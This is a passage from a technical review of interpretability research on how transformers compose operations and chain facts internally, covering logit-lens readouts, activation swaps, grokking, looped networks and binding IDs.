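2. Each colour reads from its symbol and copies that place, so red now carries "1st" and blue carries "3rd".
3. In "B S D = pink blue pink", each colour on the right reads from its own symbol and from S on the left. The first pink picks up the positions of D and S, and the difference between them shows that D is 3rd. In the same way, blue is linked to B, which is 1st.
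4. The decoder, about to write its first word, reads from the first colour in the worked example, pink, and picks up "3rd".
5. Another decoder head looks for the colour that got "3rd" in step 2. It finds blue and writes it.

The last two steps then repeat. The second colour in the example leads to "1st" and so to red, and the third leads back to "3rd" and blue.

The network uses the colours in the worked example only to mark places. In effect, it turns the example into the recipe "3rd, 1st, 3rd" and fills those places with whatever the question supplies, so the same heads can handle any rearrangement. Tang and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell which function an episode used, and these did no better than chance at any position in the network. Linear probes can't rule out a nonlinear representation, but there is no sign of a stored "S" that the network retrieves, whereas the adder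 in the other network is an identifiable part.

### Removing heads and swapping places

Removing any one head from this network made no significant difference to its performance, because several heads do each job and the others compensate for the missing one. The result therefore doesn't show that the heads are unimportant.

Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by reversing the ablation. They chose a later head, cut off every earlier head that fed into it except one, and measured how much of the later head's behaviour remained. This method finds a head even when it has backups, but it fails when the later head needs two pieces of information, as in step 3, where the positions of D and S are useful only together. For that step, the researchers removed heads one at a time. Removing either of two heads disrupted the positional information, and those two heads could supply it with every other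 encoder head removed.

They also tried to steer the network. In the episode above, for example, they could swap the places that A and B pick up in step 1 while freezing everything that comes from the worked example. If the account is right, the head in step 5 should now attend to blue wherever it would have attended to red. Its attention did move from the original colour to the swapped one, and shuffling the places at random did not have this effect.

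The answers changed less. Accuracy fell from 94% to 76%, so the network usually still gave the original answer, although the swapped colours' scores rose and the original colours' scores fell. Two other decoder heads also help to write the output, and Tang and colleagues attribute the limited effect to such backups. That is plausible, but it means the edit confirms their account of one head better than their account of the whole answer.

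The circuit also depends on the position of the function symbol. When the researchers moved the symbol to the front, so that A S B became S A B, performance dropped to chance. The network had only seen S in the middle and never learned to recognize a function anywhere else. A second network had the same set of heads, except that one head performed the roles of two. This network had three layers each in the encoder and decoder, handled functions of up to five arguments and answers of up to 16 tokens, and reached 96.0%.

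These two studies come about as close as anyone has to a complete demonstration of composition in a transformer, though neither has all the evidence. Both report good scores on withheld combinations. Exoo and colleagues also report an adder that works alone, and Tang and colleagues report an edit that moved attention to one particular colour, confirming a prediction that could easily have failed.

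The operations were also easier to trace in both studies than they would be in a language model. The researchers designed the tasks, so they knew which two operations to look for, and each network had only one task and a vocabulary of a few dozen tokens. Even so, Tang and colleagues had to do a lot of manual work to find the attention heads.

### Which training combinations are enough

Exoo and colleagues trained more networks on different mixtures of data to find out how much a network needs before it can join two operations in new ways. They tested each network after 30,000 steps. To add unseen pairs of plain numbers, a network needed training data that included about a quarter of all pairs, or roughly 870. To handle problems with two variables, it needed about one such problem for every five problems with no variables. With fewer, a network that could add well still couldn't handle two-variable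 problems.

These thresholds are for addition, where a learner can exploit the regular structure of the numbers. Chang and colleagues removed that help by making both operations random tables, so the network could only notice that certain fragments of the input are interchangeable. With 50 symbols, success on unseen combinations came suddenly, at about 20,000 training examples, or a third of the 61,000 or so possible combinations. They also proved how the requirement grows. For n symbols, and ignoring slower-growing factors, the number of examples needed is proportional to

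nᶜ, with c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

where k is the number of shared contexts a learner needs before it treats two fragments as equivalent. The measured exponent was 2.26, close to the 2.25 that the formula gives for k = 2. Doubling the number of symbols therefore calls for nearly five times as many examples. Making the networks about 20 times larger left the exponent unchanged.

More data barely helped in some tasks. When Chang and colleagues also fed one of the first operation's inputs directly into the second, the networks failed on many unseen combinations even after training on nearly all the others. One network reached 96% accuracy after 36,000 passes through the data, but it kept a separate representation of the intermediate value for each value of the input that was used twice. A search for a single intermediate variable in this network would therefore fail, despite its accuracy.

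In the networks above, the order of operations never changes and only the symbols are new. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, training small transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters and then testing them on new sequences. When each function was a random table that replaced every letter with another, networks trained only on final answers scored 0% on new sequences of every length from two to six, while networks trained to write out each intermediate string were almost perfect.

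The answer-only networks often seemed to succeed with ordinary functions, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels, but different sequences of functions can have the same effect. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most frequent letter gives the same result as taking that letter and then sorting. When Pruthi and colleagues made sure that no test sequence gave the same results as a training sequence, even on a small share of inputs, accuracy was 4%, compared with 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in training. A held-out combination is therefore a fair test only if its overall effect is also new, and many published successes probably don't meet that standard.

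Accuracy also fell when functions appeared in different positions in the test sequences than in training, even for networks that wrote out their steps. The trouble Exoo and colleagues had with b is a small example of the same problem.

Sometimes changing how the training data present the parts can fix this. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on made-up facts about 200 entities. The training data included 95% of the facts both alone and in two-step chains, and the other 5% only alone. Normally such a network can build new chains from the first group but scores near zero on chains from the second. Venuto and Venuto added a second copy of every fact, with a placeholder token that moved the fact's relation to the position it would have as the second step of a chain. The network then fully learned to chain the isolated facts, though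 none of them had appeared in a chain during training.

Each part of the training setup mattered. When only the isolated facts were in the new format, the network failed on them. When only some of the isolated facts were in it, the improvement was partial. Without any chains in training, the network couldn't chain even the ordinary facts. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format lets the network apply a second step, learned from the other facts, to the isolated ones. The results fit this explanation, but they are accuracy scores, and confirming it would take the kind of tracing that Exoo and colleagues did.

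Practice at combining operations seems to matter in language models too. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, started with a model that solved 4.8% of new four-step string problems. Further training by trial and error on single steps raised this to 14.8%, while the same amount of training on three-step problems instead raised it to 42.6%. However, their model writes out its intermediate results, so the experiment can't show whether a language model would form them internally when it answers without writing out steps.

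## Checking whether a language model computes the intermediate answer

Researchers use three steps to test whether a language model forms intermediate answers internally. First, they collect questions whose parts the model answers correctly when asked separately, because they can't study how a model uses the name of *Cape Fear*'s director if it can't produce that name. They then run the model on the combined question and look for the intermediate answer, f(x), in each layer. Finally, they replace or remove what they found and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

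Two groups did much of the early work in 2024, as Pan and colleagues describe in their survey. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, who used the question about the singer of "Superstition", found that Llama 2 models reliably recalled the bridge entity but often failed to apply the second step to it. In *Hopping Too Late*, Eden Biran and colleagues found that early layers identify the bridge entity and later layers use it to finish the answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick then ran the test on 18 kinds of task and found that the same model forms a readable intermediate answer for some tasks but not for others.

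### Getting both steps right and the combination wrong

Khandelwal and Pavlick gave each model ten solved examples and then a new item. For instance, the model might see ten film titles, each followed by a year, and then *Cape Fear*. The correct answer is 1942, the year its director, Martin Scorsese, was born, but the prompt doesn't mention directors or births. The researchers left these out to avoid pushing the model towards working in steps.

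They measured failures by the compositionality gap, a term that Ofir Press and colleagues introduced in 2022 when they tested the GPT-3 models:

gap = items with every step right but the combination wrong ÷ items with every step right

For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. The researchers also compared a wider set of models on 100 items from each of four tasks. These models were all available by 2025, and stronger ones have since been released.

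| Comparison | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. The gap was no smaller for the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model than for the 70-billion-parameter one. The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before they answered, so their smaller gaps don't show that they are better at combining steps internally.

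Some of the failures may also come from the lack of an instruction, which leaves the model to work out what the task is as well as do it. When the researchers added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap fell more steeply with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model came much closer to closing it.

### Compositional and direct processing

The gap doesn't show how a model gets the other combinations right. To find out, Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens to every layer of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and noted where the intermediate answer ranked among all the words in the vocabulary. They scored it as one divided by its rank, so first place scores 1 and tenth place 0.1. They used the intermediate answer's highest score in any layer to measure how compositional the processing was.

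The results differed between tasks. When the model had to give the opposite of an English word in Spanish, the English opposite became readable first. For "bogus", the researchers could read "authentic" in the middle layers, before "auténtico". When the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no readable trace of the director, even though the model gave the right year and could name the director when asked. They call the first pattern compositional processing and the second direct processing.

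Across all tasks, 82% of items scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, and in four other models the share was between 77% and 85%. Nearly every item was compositional in the Spanish task and direct in the film task. But items in the same task can also differ. When the model had to add 100 to a number and double the result, the items' scores were spread much more evenly.

Direct processing includes more than lookup. The model may have stored the year for *Cape Fear*, or it may have used a heuristic based on the film's age. It may even have computed "Scorsese" in a form that the logit lens can't read. However, Khandelwal and Pavlick got broadly similar results when they repeated the analysis with another readout, which inserts a middle-layer vector into a separate prompt about repeating words and records what the model predicts next.

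Across tasks, the measure of compositional processing accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.22). With all tasks pooled, the intermediate answer was clearer when the final answer was right, but Khandelwal and Pavlick suspect this is because the right and wrong answers came mostly from different tasks. Within individual tasks, the intermediate answer was often clearly present even when the final answer was wrong, so its presence is a poor guide to whether the model will get a particular question right. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect compositional processing to help more with new combinations, but they didn't test this.

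### Predicting the mechanism from the geometry of words

Why would a model compose for one task and not for another? Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for an answer in the vectors that represent words at the two ends of the network. Each token has an input vector, or embedding, which enters the first layer, and an output vector, or unembedding, which the final readout uses to score it. In older systems that represented words as vectors, a single shift could often capture a whole relation. The step from "France" to "Paris", for example, was roughly the same as the step from "Italy" to "Rome". The researchers asked whether one shift could also capture an entire two-step task:

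output vector of g(f(x)) ≈ input vector of x + t

Here t is a fixed vector for the task. They estimated t from 100 items and measured how closely the formula predicted the output vectors of the remaining items. The better the formula fitted a task, the weaker the trace of an intermediate answer, with r² = 0.65 across the 12 tasks that had enough correct items. The average r² across all the models they analyzed was 0.66.

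They suggest that training determines which operations a model treats as basic. If a model represents the whole mapping from x to g(f(x)) well, it can compute g(f(x)) directly. Otherwise, it computes f(x) first and then applies g. This would explain why a model can internally process two tasks with the same formal structure in different ways.

The correlation is interesting but doesn't establish the explanation. Three of the 12 tasks translate opposites and differ only in the target language. With the second readout, r² for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell to 0.30. The shift also can't be the whole mechanism. For a film, x is the average of the input vectors of the words in the title, and the average of "Cape" and "Fear" can hardly contain the director's birth year, 1942. Directors' birth years fall within a few decades, so a shift that only pointed towards twentieth-century years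 might fit quite well. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to change the geometry and check whether the mechanism changed too.

### Replacing the intermediate answer

In an appendix, Khandelwal and Pavlick checked whether the model uses the intermediate answers they had read from it. They took a vector from a run that translated one word's opposite into German and inserted it into a run that translated another word's opposite into Spanish. For example, the German run might turn "hot" into "kalt" (cold), while the Spanish run starts with "bogus". If the later layers translate whatever opposite they receive, the Spanish run's output should move towards "frío", the Spanish for "cold".

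It did, though only partly. On average, the swap lowered the researchers' measure for the original Spanish answer by 0.95 but raised it for the new Spanish answer by only 0.20. Nothing in the German run called for the new Spanish answer, so this rise is good evidence that the model translated the inserted opposite. But the measure for the new German answer rose by 0.24, so the inserted vector must also have carried either the finished German word or an instruction to translate into German.

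The effects were smaller in tasks that went from a product to its company's chief executive or headquarters, though they were larger for items that had shown compositional processing. In the arithmetic tasks, the swap mainly raised the answer from the other run, so the researchers may just have moved a finished answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner swap in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study traced how the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", using a map built from 30 million features that stood in for the model's MLPs. In the map, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". There was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two steps.

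The researchers then tested the map on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features that favour naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. They also found the features for California by running the same question about Oakland. When they put these in place of the Texas features in the Dallas question, the model answered "Sacramento". Dallas was still in the prompt, so the direct path should still have favoured Austin, but it was too weak to keep Austin as the answer. The researchers had to intervene more strongly when the replacement for Texas wasn't a US state.

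This is one of the clearest demonstrations of a large model using a bridge entity, but it is a single example that the researchers chose because it worked. They got satisfying insight from their maps for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist and don't say how common they are.

### Swaps across many questions

In July 2026, Anthropic published a more systematic test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using a refinement of the logit lens called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculated how small changes to that layer's vector would affect the words the model produces at that point in the text or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. This gave them a direction at each layer for every word in the vocabulary, which they could use to read a concept or replace it.

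One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" became readable in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the vectors and changed nothing else, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, each time with a random replacement of the same kind. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

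The direction for "ant" might have contained some of the answer "6", in which case the swap would just have inserted the answer. To rule this out, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer itself at different depths. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as one would expect if later layers still had to work out the number of legs.

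The same swap also worked with different second steps. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a larger test that also covered months, animals and number words, the swap produced the answer matching the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Failures were most common when the lens had picked up the original concept only weakly. Some may therefore reflect the lens's limits, and in others the model may not have used that concept.

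The researchers also removed intermediate concepts by erasing the ten most active word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across a wide range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, but it still did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and on finding answers in a passage. Because this method removes more than one intermediate answer, it shows less about any particular chain of reasoning than the swaps do.

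### Whether the steps appear in order

The order in which answers become readable can suggest that a model is composing steps, but in chains of facts this order doesn't always match the order of the steps. In Opus 4.5, the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 produced 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, and experiments that replaced vectors at different depths confirmed the order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on chains of up to four facts. In the longer chains, the final answer often became readable no later than the first bridge entity. For four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer first appeared at the end of the question at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity appeared at the subject's position at layer 5.6. The researchers saw no such reversal in two-step questions.

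The researchers propose that early layers retrieve many associated facts at once and later attention layers select among them. On this view, an early trace of the answer is provisional. When they corrupted the early vectors, the correct answer became less probable, especially in the weaker model and on longer chains. An early trace of the answer doesn't rule out composition, because confirming it might still require the intermediate answer. Replacing the intermediate answer is a more direct test of composition than comparing the layers at which words become readable.

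### How well newer models chain facts without writing the steps

With real facts, there is always some chance that the training text contained the answer to the combined question. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids this by training language models further on invented facts. The models failed to chain two invented facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with models trained from scratch. However, the models in the 2024 study could chain an invented fact with a real one. Nobody had written down the answers to these mixed questions, so the successes are strong evidence of composition.

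When a test uses real facts, the best defence against memorised answers is to combine facts that rarely occur together. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) asked models, for example, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year (1900 + the atomic number of technetium). Technetium is element 43, so the answer is the 1943 winner, George de Hevesy. The models had to answer immediately, without writing any steps. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored below 5%.

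| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% (31% with filler) | 5% (7% with filler) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% (60% with filler) | 18% (34% with filler) |

The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. It adds no information but gives the model more token positions at which to compute. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off its reasoning, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly, and estimates a little under a 10% chance that this seriously inflated the scores. Later models may do better than Gemini 3 Pro, which was new when Greenblatt tested it, but progress hasn't been steady. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right but did worse than the older Opus 4 at chaining them.

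Smaller models can fail even when the prompt contains both facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens. The prompts gave birth years for three people, followed by statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and the models had to give Bob's birth year. The largest transformers scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three years, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added. By contrast, Opus 4.5 could chain two or three steps perfectly when Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem.

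*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) looked at what happens inside two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, while they process filler. One task asked for the final letter of a place name that the model first had to work out, such as the capital of Haryana in India. DeepSeek V3 scored 61% without filler and 70% with it, and Kimi K2 scored 69% without it and 75% with it.

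Another task was to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. With ten dots after the question, the researchers used the logit lens to read the first number in the early dots, the second in later dots, and the sum just before the answer. In a simpler task with one recalled number and one given number, they replaced the stored vectors at 100 dots with those from a question about a different fact. The other question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The model therefore used information in the dots, though it usually had other ways to reach an answer as well. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum of two recalled numbers wrong, both numbers were still readable in the dots, but their sum was not.

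## Finding why a network that knows two facts fails to chain them

Language models learn from too much text for anyone to check which facts they have seen combined, so researchers studying why chaining fails train small transformers from scratch on invented facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) introduced the design that most later studies follow. They created 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each with its own meaningless token, and linked every entity to others through 20 randomly chosen relations.

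This gives 40,000 facts. With names added for illustration, two of them might be "Ava's teacher is Ben" and "Ben's doctor is Cal". The network receives the first fact as three tokens (Ava, teacher, Ben) and the chain of both facts as four (Ava, teacher, doctor, Cal). The chain omits Ben, the bridge entity.

The network trains on every fact individually, but its training chains use only 95% of the facts, as in the later work by Venuto and Venuto. The other 5% are the isolated facts. If the network can recall an isolated fact but can't use it in a chain, missing knowledge isn't the cause of the failure.

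### Two copies of each fact

The network fitted its training data in about 14,000 steps, but at that point it correctly answered fewer than 10% of new chains made from the 95%. After about 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them correctly, which is another case of grokking. It still scored zero on chains of two isolated facts, even after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and interchange interventions to trace how the network answers. The lower layers identify Ben as Ava's teacher and hold Ben in the vector at "teacher". The upper layers then combine Ben with "doctor" to retrieve Cal. Information never flows back down, so the network needs one copy of its facts in the lower layers for first steps and another in the upper layers for second steps. Training doesn't push the network to store a fact in the upper layers unless a training chain uses that fact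 as a second step. The network therefore stores an isolated fact only in the lower layers, which it has already passed by the time it has found Ben.

The two copies also help explain the timing of grokking. A memorizing network must store every chain, while a composing network stores each fact at most twice, so composing saves more storage when there are more chains per fact. The speed of generalization depended on this ratio and hardly at all on the total amount of data. With 18 chains per fact, the network reached 96.7% on new chains before it had finished fitting the training data.

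A second task supports the explanation. When the network had to compare two entities, for example by age, it could look up both ages in parallel in the same lower layers. It therefore needed only one copy of each fact, and it succeeded with isolated facts too.

### The second step is the bottleneck

Wang and colleagues didn't test chains that mix the two kinds of fact. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) added these in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, making four types of test question. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports the following results for an eight-layer transformer after 3.5 million training steps. "Chained" means the fact is among the 95% used in training chains.

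| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chained | Chained, in a new combination | Near 100%, after a delay |
| Isolated | Chained | Over 80%, after a longer delay |
| Chained | Isolated | Near zero |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near zero |

Ye and colleagues also tried training data in which some facts appeared alone and as first steps, but never as second steps. The network consistently failed on questions that needed one of these facts as the second step, so seeing a fact used as a first step was not enough.

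The first step is easier because each position in a transformer can use only what comes before it, so the vector at "teacher" is the same whether the next token is "Ben" or "doctor". When the network learns the single fact, it also trains the vector that a chain would use. This worked when isolated facts made up 20% of the total but failed at 50% and 70%. Ye and colleagues regard the success as a side effect of the shared vector and don't think the network has learned a general first step.

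### What the upper layers learn

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* looks for where the second step breaks down. With the logit lens, Ben is clearly readable at "teacher" by layer 5. In later layers, the vector at "doctor" stops favouring the word "doctor" and starts favouring Cal, so the second step begins there.

Ye and colleagues could already read the bridge entity from layer 5 in 92.1% of cases for chained facts while their network was still only memorizing, so the newer study tested the vector with a swap. Suppose Dan's boss is also Ben. The researchers replaced the layer-5 vector at "teacher" in the question about Ava with the one from "Dan, boss". If the network represents Ben the same way in both contexts, it should still answer Cal. They also replaced the vector at "doctor" with one from a question with a different answer, to make sure that Cal wasn't already stored there.

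Early in training, the swap usually failed. With vectors from chained facts, its success rate rose at the same time as the network's accuracy on new chains of chained facts. With vectors from isolated facts, it rose later, along with accuracy on chains that begin with an isolated fact. Once the network had learned to represent Ben consistently, it could reuse what it had learned about him. Since isolated facts also eventually produce a usable representation of Ben, the remaining failures must come from the layers above.

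The researchers then compared what those layers do for single facts and for chains. One linear transformation of the layer-5 vector predicted the final vector almost perfectly for single facts, but the fit was much worse for chains. When the network answers "Ben, doctor", its lower layers find Cal, and its upper layers only have to convert the internal representation of Cal into the output. For a chain, the upper layers have to apply "doctor" to an internal representation of Ben, which single facts don't train them to do.

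A good linear fit is only indirect evidence, but an intervention supported the same conclusion. Preventing the relation's position from reading the entity in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy on single facts only slightly, but preventing "doctor" from reading "teacher" in the same layers reduced accuracy on chains almost to zero.

### Testing the diagnosis with two remedies

If chaining fails because the upper layers had too little training, training them directly should help. The researchers collected the layer-5 vectors for all entities and relations, fed pairs such as the vectors for Ben and "doctor" straight into layer 6, and trained layers 6 to 8 to output Cal. They did this for the isolated facts, without adding any chains that contained them. Accuracy on both failing question types rose substantially within 7,750 steps. This is good evidence for the diagnosis, although the method works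 only if researchers already know where the network holds the bridge entity.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the upper layers on the ordinary input vectors for Ben and "doctor" instead. The network then answered nearly all chains with a chained first fact and an isolated second fact. But on chains with an isolated first fact and a chained second fact, accuracy fell from over 80% to about 6%. The upper layers need both to store the second fact and to receive the entity in a form they can use.

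The other remedy addresses both needs by running the same layers twice:

first pass: h₁ = F(h₀)

second pass: h₂ = F(h₁)

Here h₀ stands for the input vectors and F for the stack of layers. The layers that learned who Ben's doctor is now also carry out the second step, so the network needs only one copy of the fact. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing weights this way allowed a network to chain isolated facts, though it learned slowly. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looping raised accuracy on chains of two isolated facts from near zero to 84%, though an appendix gives about 60%. Looping also made the network's internal representation of Ben, the bridge entity, resemble the one it forms when Ben appears in the input. The cosine similarity between the bridge entity's representation at layer 5 and its representation one layer after the input was 0.81, compared with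 about zero in the standard network.

Extra computation doesn't explain the improvement. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) compared a four-layer block run twice with an ordinary eight-layer transformer that used the same amount of computation. The looped network learned to chain isolated facts, but the ordinary one never did, even though its bridge entities were readable. Running the block four times instead of twice cut the training needed from about 7,000 passes through the data to 2,000.

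### When looping is not enough

Looping worked much less well in a harder test in *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The test used two separate sets of 500 entities with the same relations, and the training chains came only from the first set. A looped network correctly answered 71.1% of new chains from the first set but only 8.3% from the second. Yet in both sets, it gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 after the first pass, and it could recall every individual fact in one pass.

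The trouble was the form in which the second pass received the bridge entity. Its vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the entity's ordinary input vector. Without any further training, Fu and colleagues mixed the two between passes:

new vector = (1 − α) × old vector + α × input vector of the most probable entity

Accuracy on the second set rose to 25.9% with α = 0.1 and approached 100% with α at about 0.5. This is the clearest evidence that a network can have both the fact and the bridge entity and still fail because the entity is represented in an unfamiliar form.

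Fu and colleagues then built a similar correction into the network at every position and reported near-perfect accuracy. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, couldn't reproduce this result. In 32 runs, their version never got more than 2% of the second set's chains right. It had learned a shortcut, memorizing the training answers in the first pass and copying them in the second. When Zhang and Chen replaced the copied answer with a wrong entity, the network gave that entity on every test question. When they removed the correction at the answer position only, two runs reached 97% and 100%. The *DiscoLoop* paper leaves out some training settings, and these may account for the difference.

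Plain looping did even worse in Zhang and Chen's experiments, at 1.2% or less. They trained on two or four chains per fact, while the successful experiments used about seven or more, so looping may help only when there are many chains per fact.

Zhang and Chen's own design passes the bridge entity to the second pass as an ordinary input vector and prevents the network from copying its first guess. The best version reached about 99% when they trained it to predict only the answer, as most of these studies do. When they trained it to predict every token, as language models do, the same design peaked at 78% on average and then fell to 49%. It still recalled all the single facts and nearly always found the right bridge entity, so the failure was again in the second step. They don't know why.

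Looped networks also have trouble with facts they learn later. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took networks with shared layers that could already chain isolated facts and taught them 2,000 new facts. The networks could often use a new fact as the first step straight away. When the new fact was the second step, they found the bridge entity but failed to answer. A missing second copy of the fact can't easily explain this, because the same layers handle both steps. The form of the bridge entity might explain it, but He and colleagues didn't test that.

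They also produced what they call fake grokking. They added training chains that used every isolated fact as the second step but never as the first. Accuracy on unseen chains still jumped late in training, but the correct bridge entity didn't appear in the middle layers, and the network later failed to combine new facts with old ones. A late jump in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned to compose.

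### Changing the data instead of the network

As described earlier, Venuto and Venuto made isolated facts usable without looping. They used an ordinary transformer and added a placeholder that moves each fact to the position of a second step. Their result fits the finding that a fact needs exposure in the right role. It fits the layer explanation less well, because the network still receives Ben as an ordinary token and could still find Cal in its lower layers.

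Venuto and Venuto got complete success only on a small, dense set of 200 entities and 20 relations. With the original 2,000 entities and 200 relations, accuracy on isolated facts improved but hadn't reached 100% when training ended. Giving the new format to only some of the isolated facts had helped partially in the small set but didn't help at all in the large one. More training might change this.

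### Facts from the real world

The strongest evidence outside invented data comes from *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, which trained looped networks on natural-language questions built from Wikidata5M, a large collection of real facts. It tested two designs, one in the style of GPT-2 and one in the style of Llama.

| First fact, second fact | Invented, GPT | Invented, Llama | Wikidata, GPT | Wikidata, Llama |
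|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chained, chained | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Isolated, chained | 97% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Chained, isolated | 97% | 83% | 79% | 74% |
| Isolated, isolated | 84% | 54% | 66% | 62% |

Looping clearly helps with real facts too, but the researchers chose those facts to suit the test. They started from the 100 best-connected people in the database and took their neighbours, which gave them 7.2 training chains per fact. A common set of multi-step questions based on Wikipedia has only about 0.5. They also removed questions that a network could answer by guessing a common result. Ordinary text has fewer chains per fact and isn't filtered in this way.

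The failure itself does occur in more natural language. Karmim and colleagues trained models on written biographies and found that the models could chain facts only about entities that had appeared in chains during training. This may also explain why the language models described earlier could chain an invented fact with a real one but not two invented facts. The real fact may already have served as a second step in the training text.

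It is unclear whether the remedies would help a full-sized language model. Fu and colleagues pretrained their corrected design on ordinary text and got lower training loss and better benchmark scores than with plain looping, but these scores don't show whether the model chains facts internally. Writing out the bridge entity remains more reliable. In 2025, Xinhao Yao and colleagues trained networks to do this in the same invented world of 2,000 entities, and the networks correctly answered nearly 100% of chains made from two isolated facts.

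## Tracing how a model ties names to values and retrieves them

In most of the chaining experiments, the networks had learned their facts in training. A language model also has to use facts that first appear in a prompt. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", it should answer "Ann". The next prompt may pair the same names and foods differently, so the model has to represent the pairing in its internal vectors rather than in its weights.

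Besides representing the four words, the model needs some record of which person goes with which food, because "Pete loves pie, Ann loves jam" has the same words but the opposite answer. Researchers call this the binding problem. Psychologists use the same term when they study how people see a green square and a blue circle without mixing up the colours.

### Labels shared by a name and its value

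In an influential early paper, *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that a model attaches the same label, which they called a binding ID, to a name and its value. Their main experiments used a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. A typical prompt placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked for Bob's city. On their account, Alice and France carry one label, Bob and Thailand another, and the model answers by finding the country whose label matches Bob's.

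The researchers first replaced the vectors at "France" with the vectors at the first country in a different prompt. The model then linked Alice to the new country and still linked Bob to Thailand. In another test, they changed the model's position information so that the two names gradually moved past each other. The answers hardly changed, so the model wasn't pairing each name with the nearest country.

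Feng and Steinhardt also suggested a simple form for the labels. Tensor products, an older theory of binding, combine vectors by multiplying them, but here the model would only have to add:

vector at a country = vector for the country + vector for its label

vector at a name = vector for the name + vector for its label

If this is right, researchers should be able to swap the labels without changing the words. To get the difference between the two labels, they subtracted the vectors at the first country from those at the second and averaged over 500 samples, so that the particular countries cancelled out. They then added this difference at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand". After this swap, the model should place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

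| Labels exchanged | Original answer for the first person | Original answer for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' | 0% | 3% |
| The names' | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The scoring compared only the two candidate answers, so a score near zero means that the model almost always chose the other person's answer. The last row is the most convincing because the second edit cancelled the first, whereas edits that simply damaged the vectors would have done more damage together. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

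The labels also worked outside the task they came from. In prompts with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with ones taken from a task about coloured shapes. Accuracy was 71%, compared with 88% for labels from the original task and 33% for guessing. They found such labels in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, although one question-answering task involved a different mechanism.

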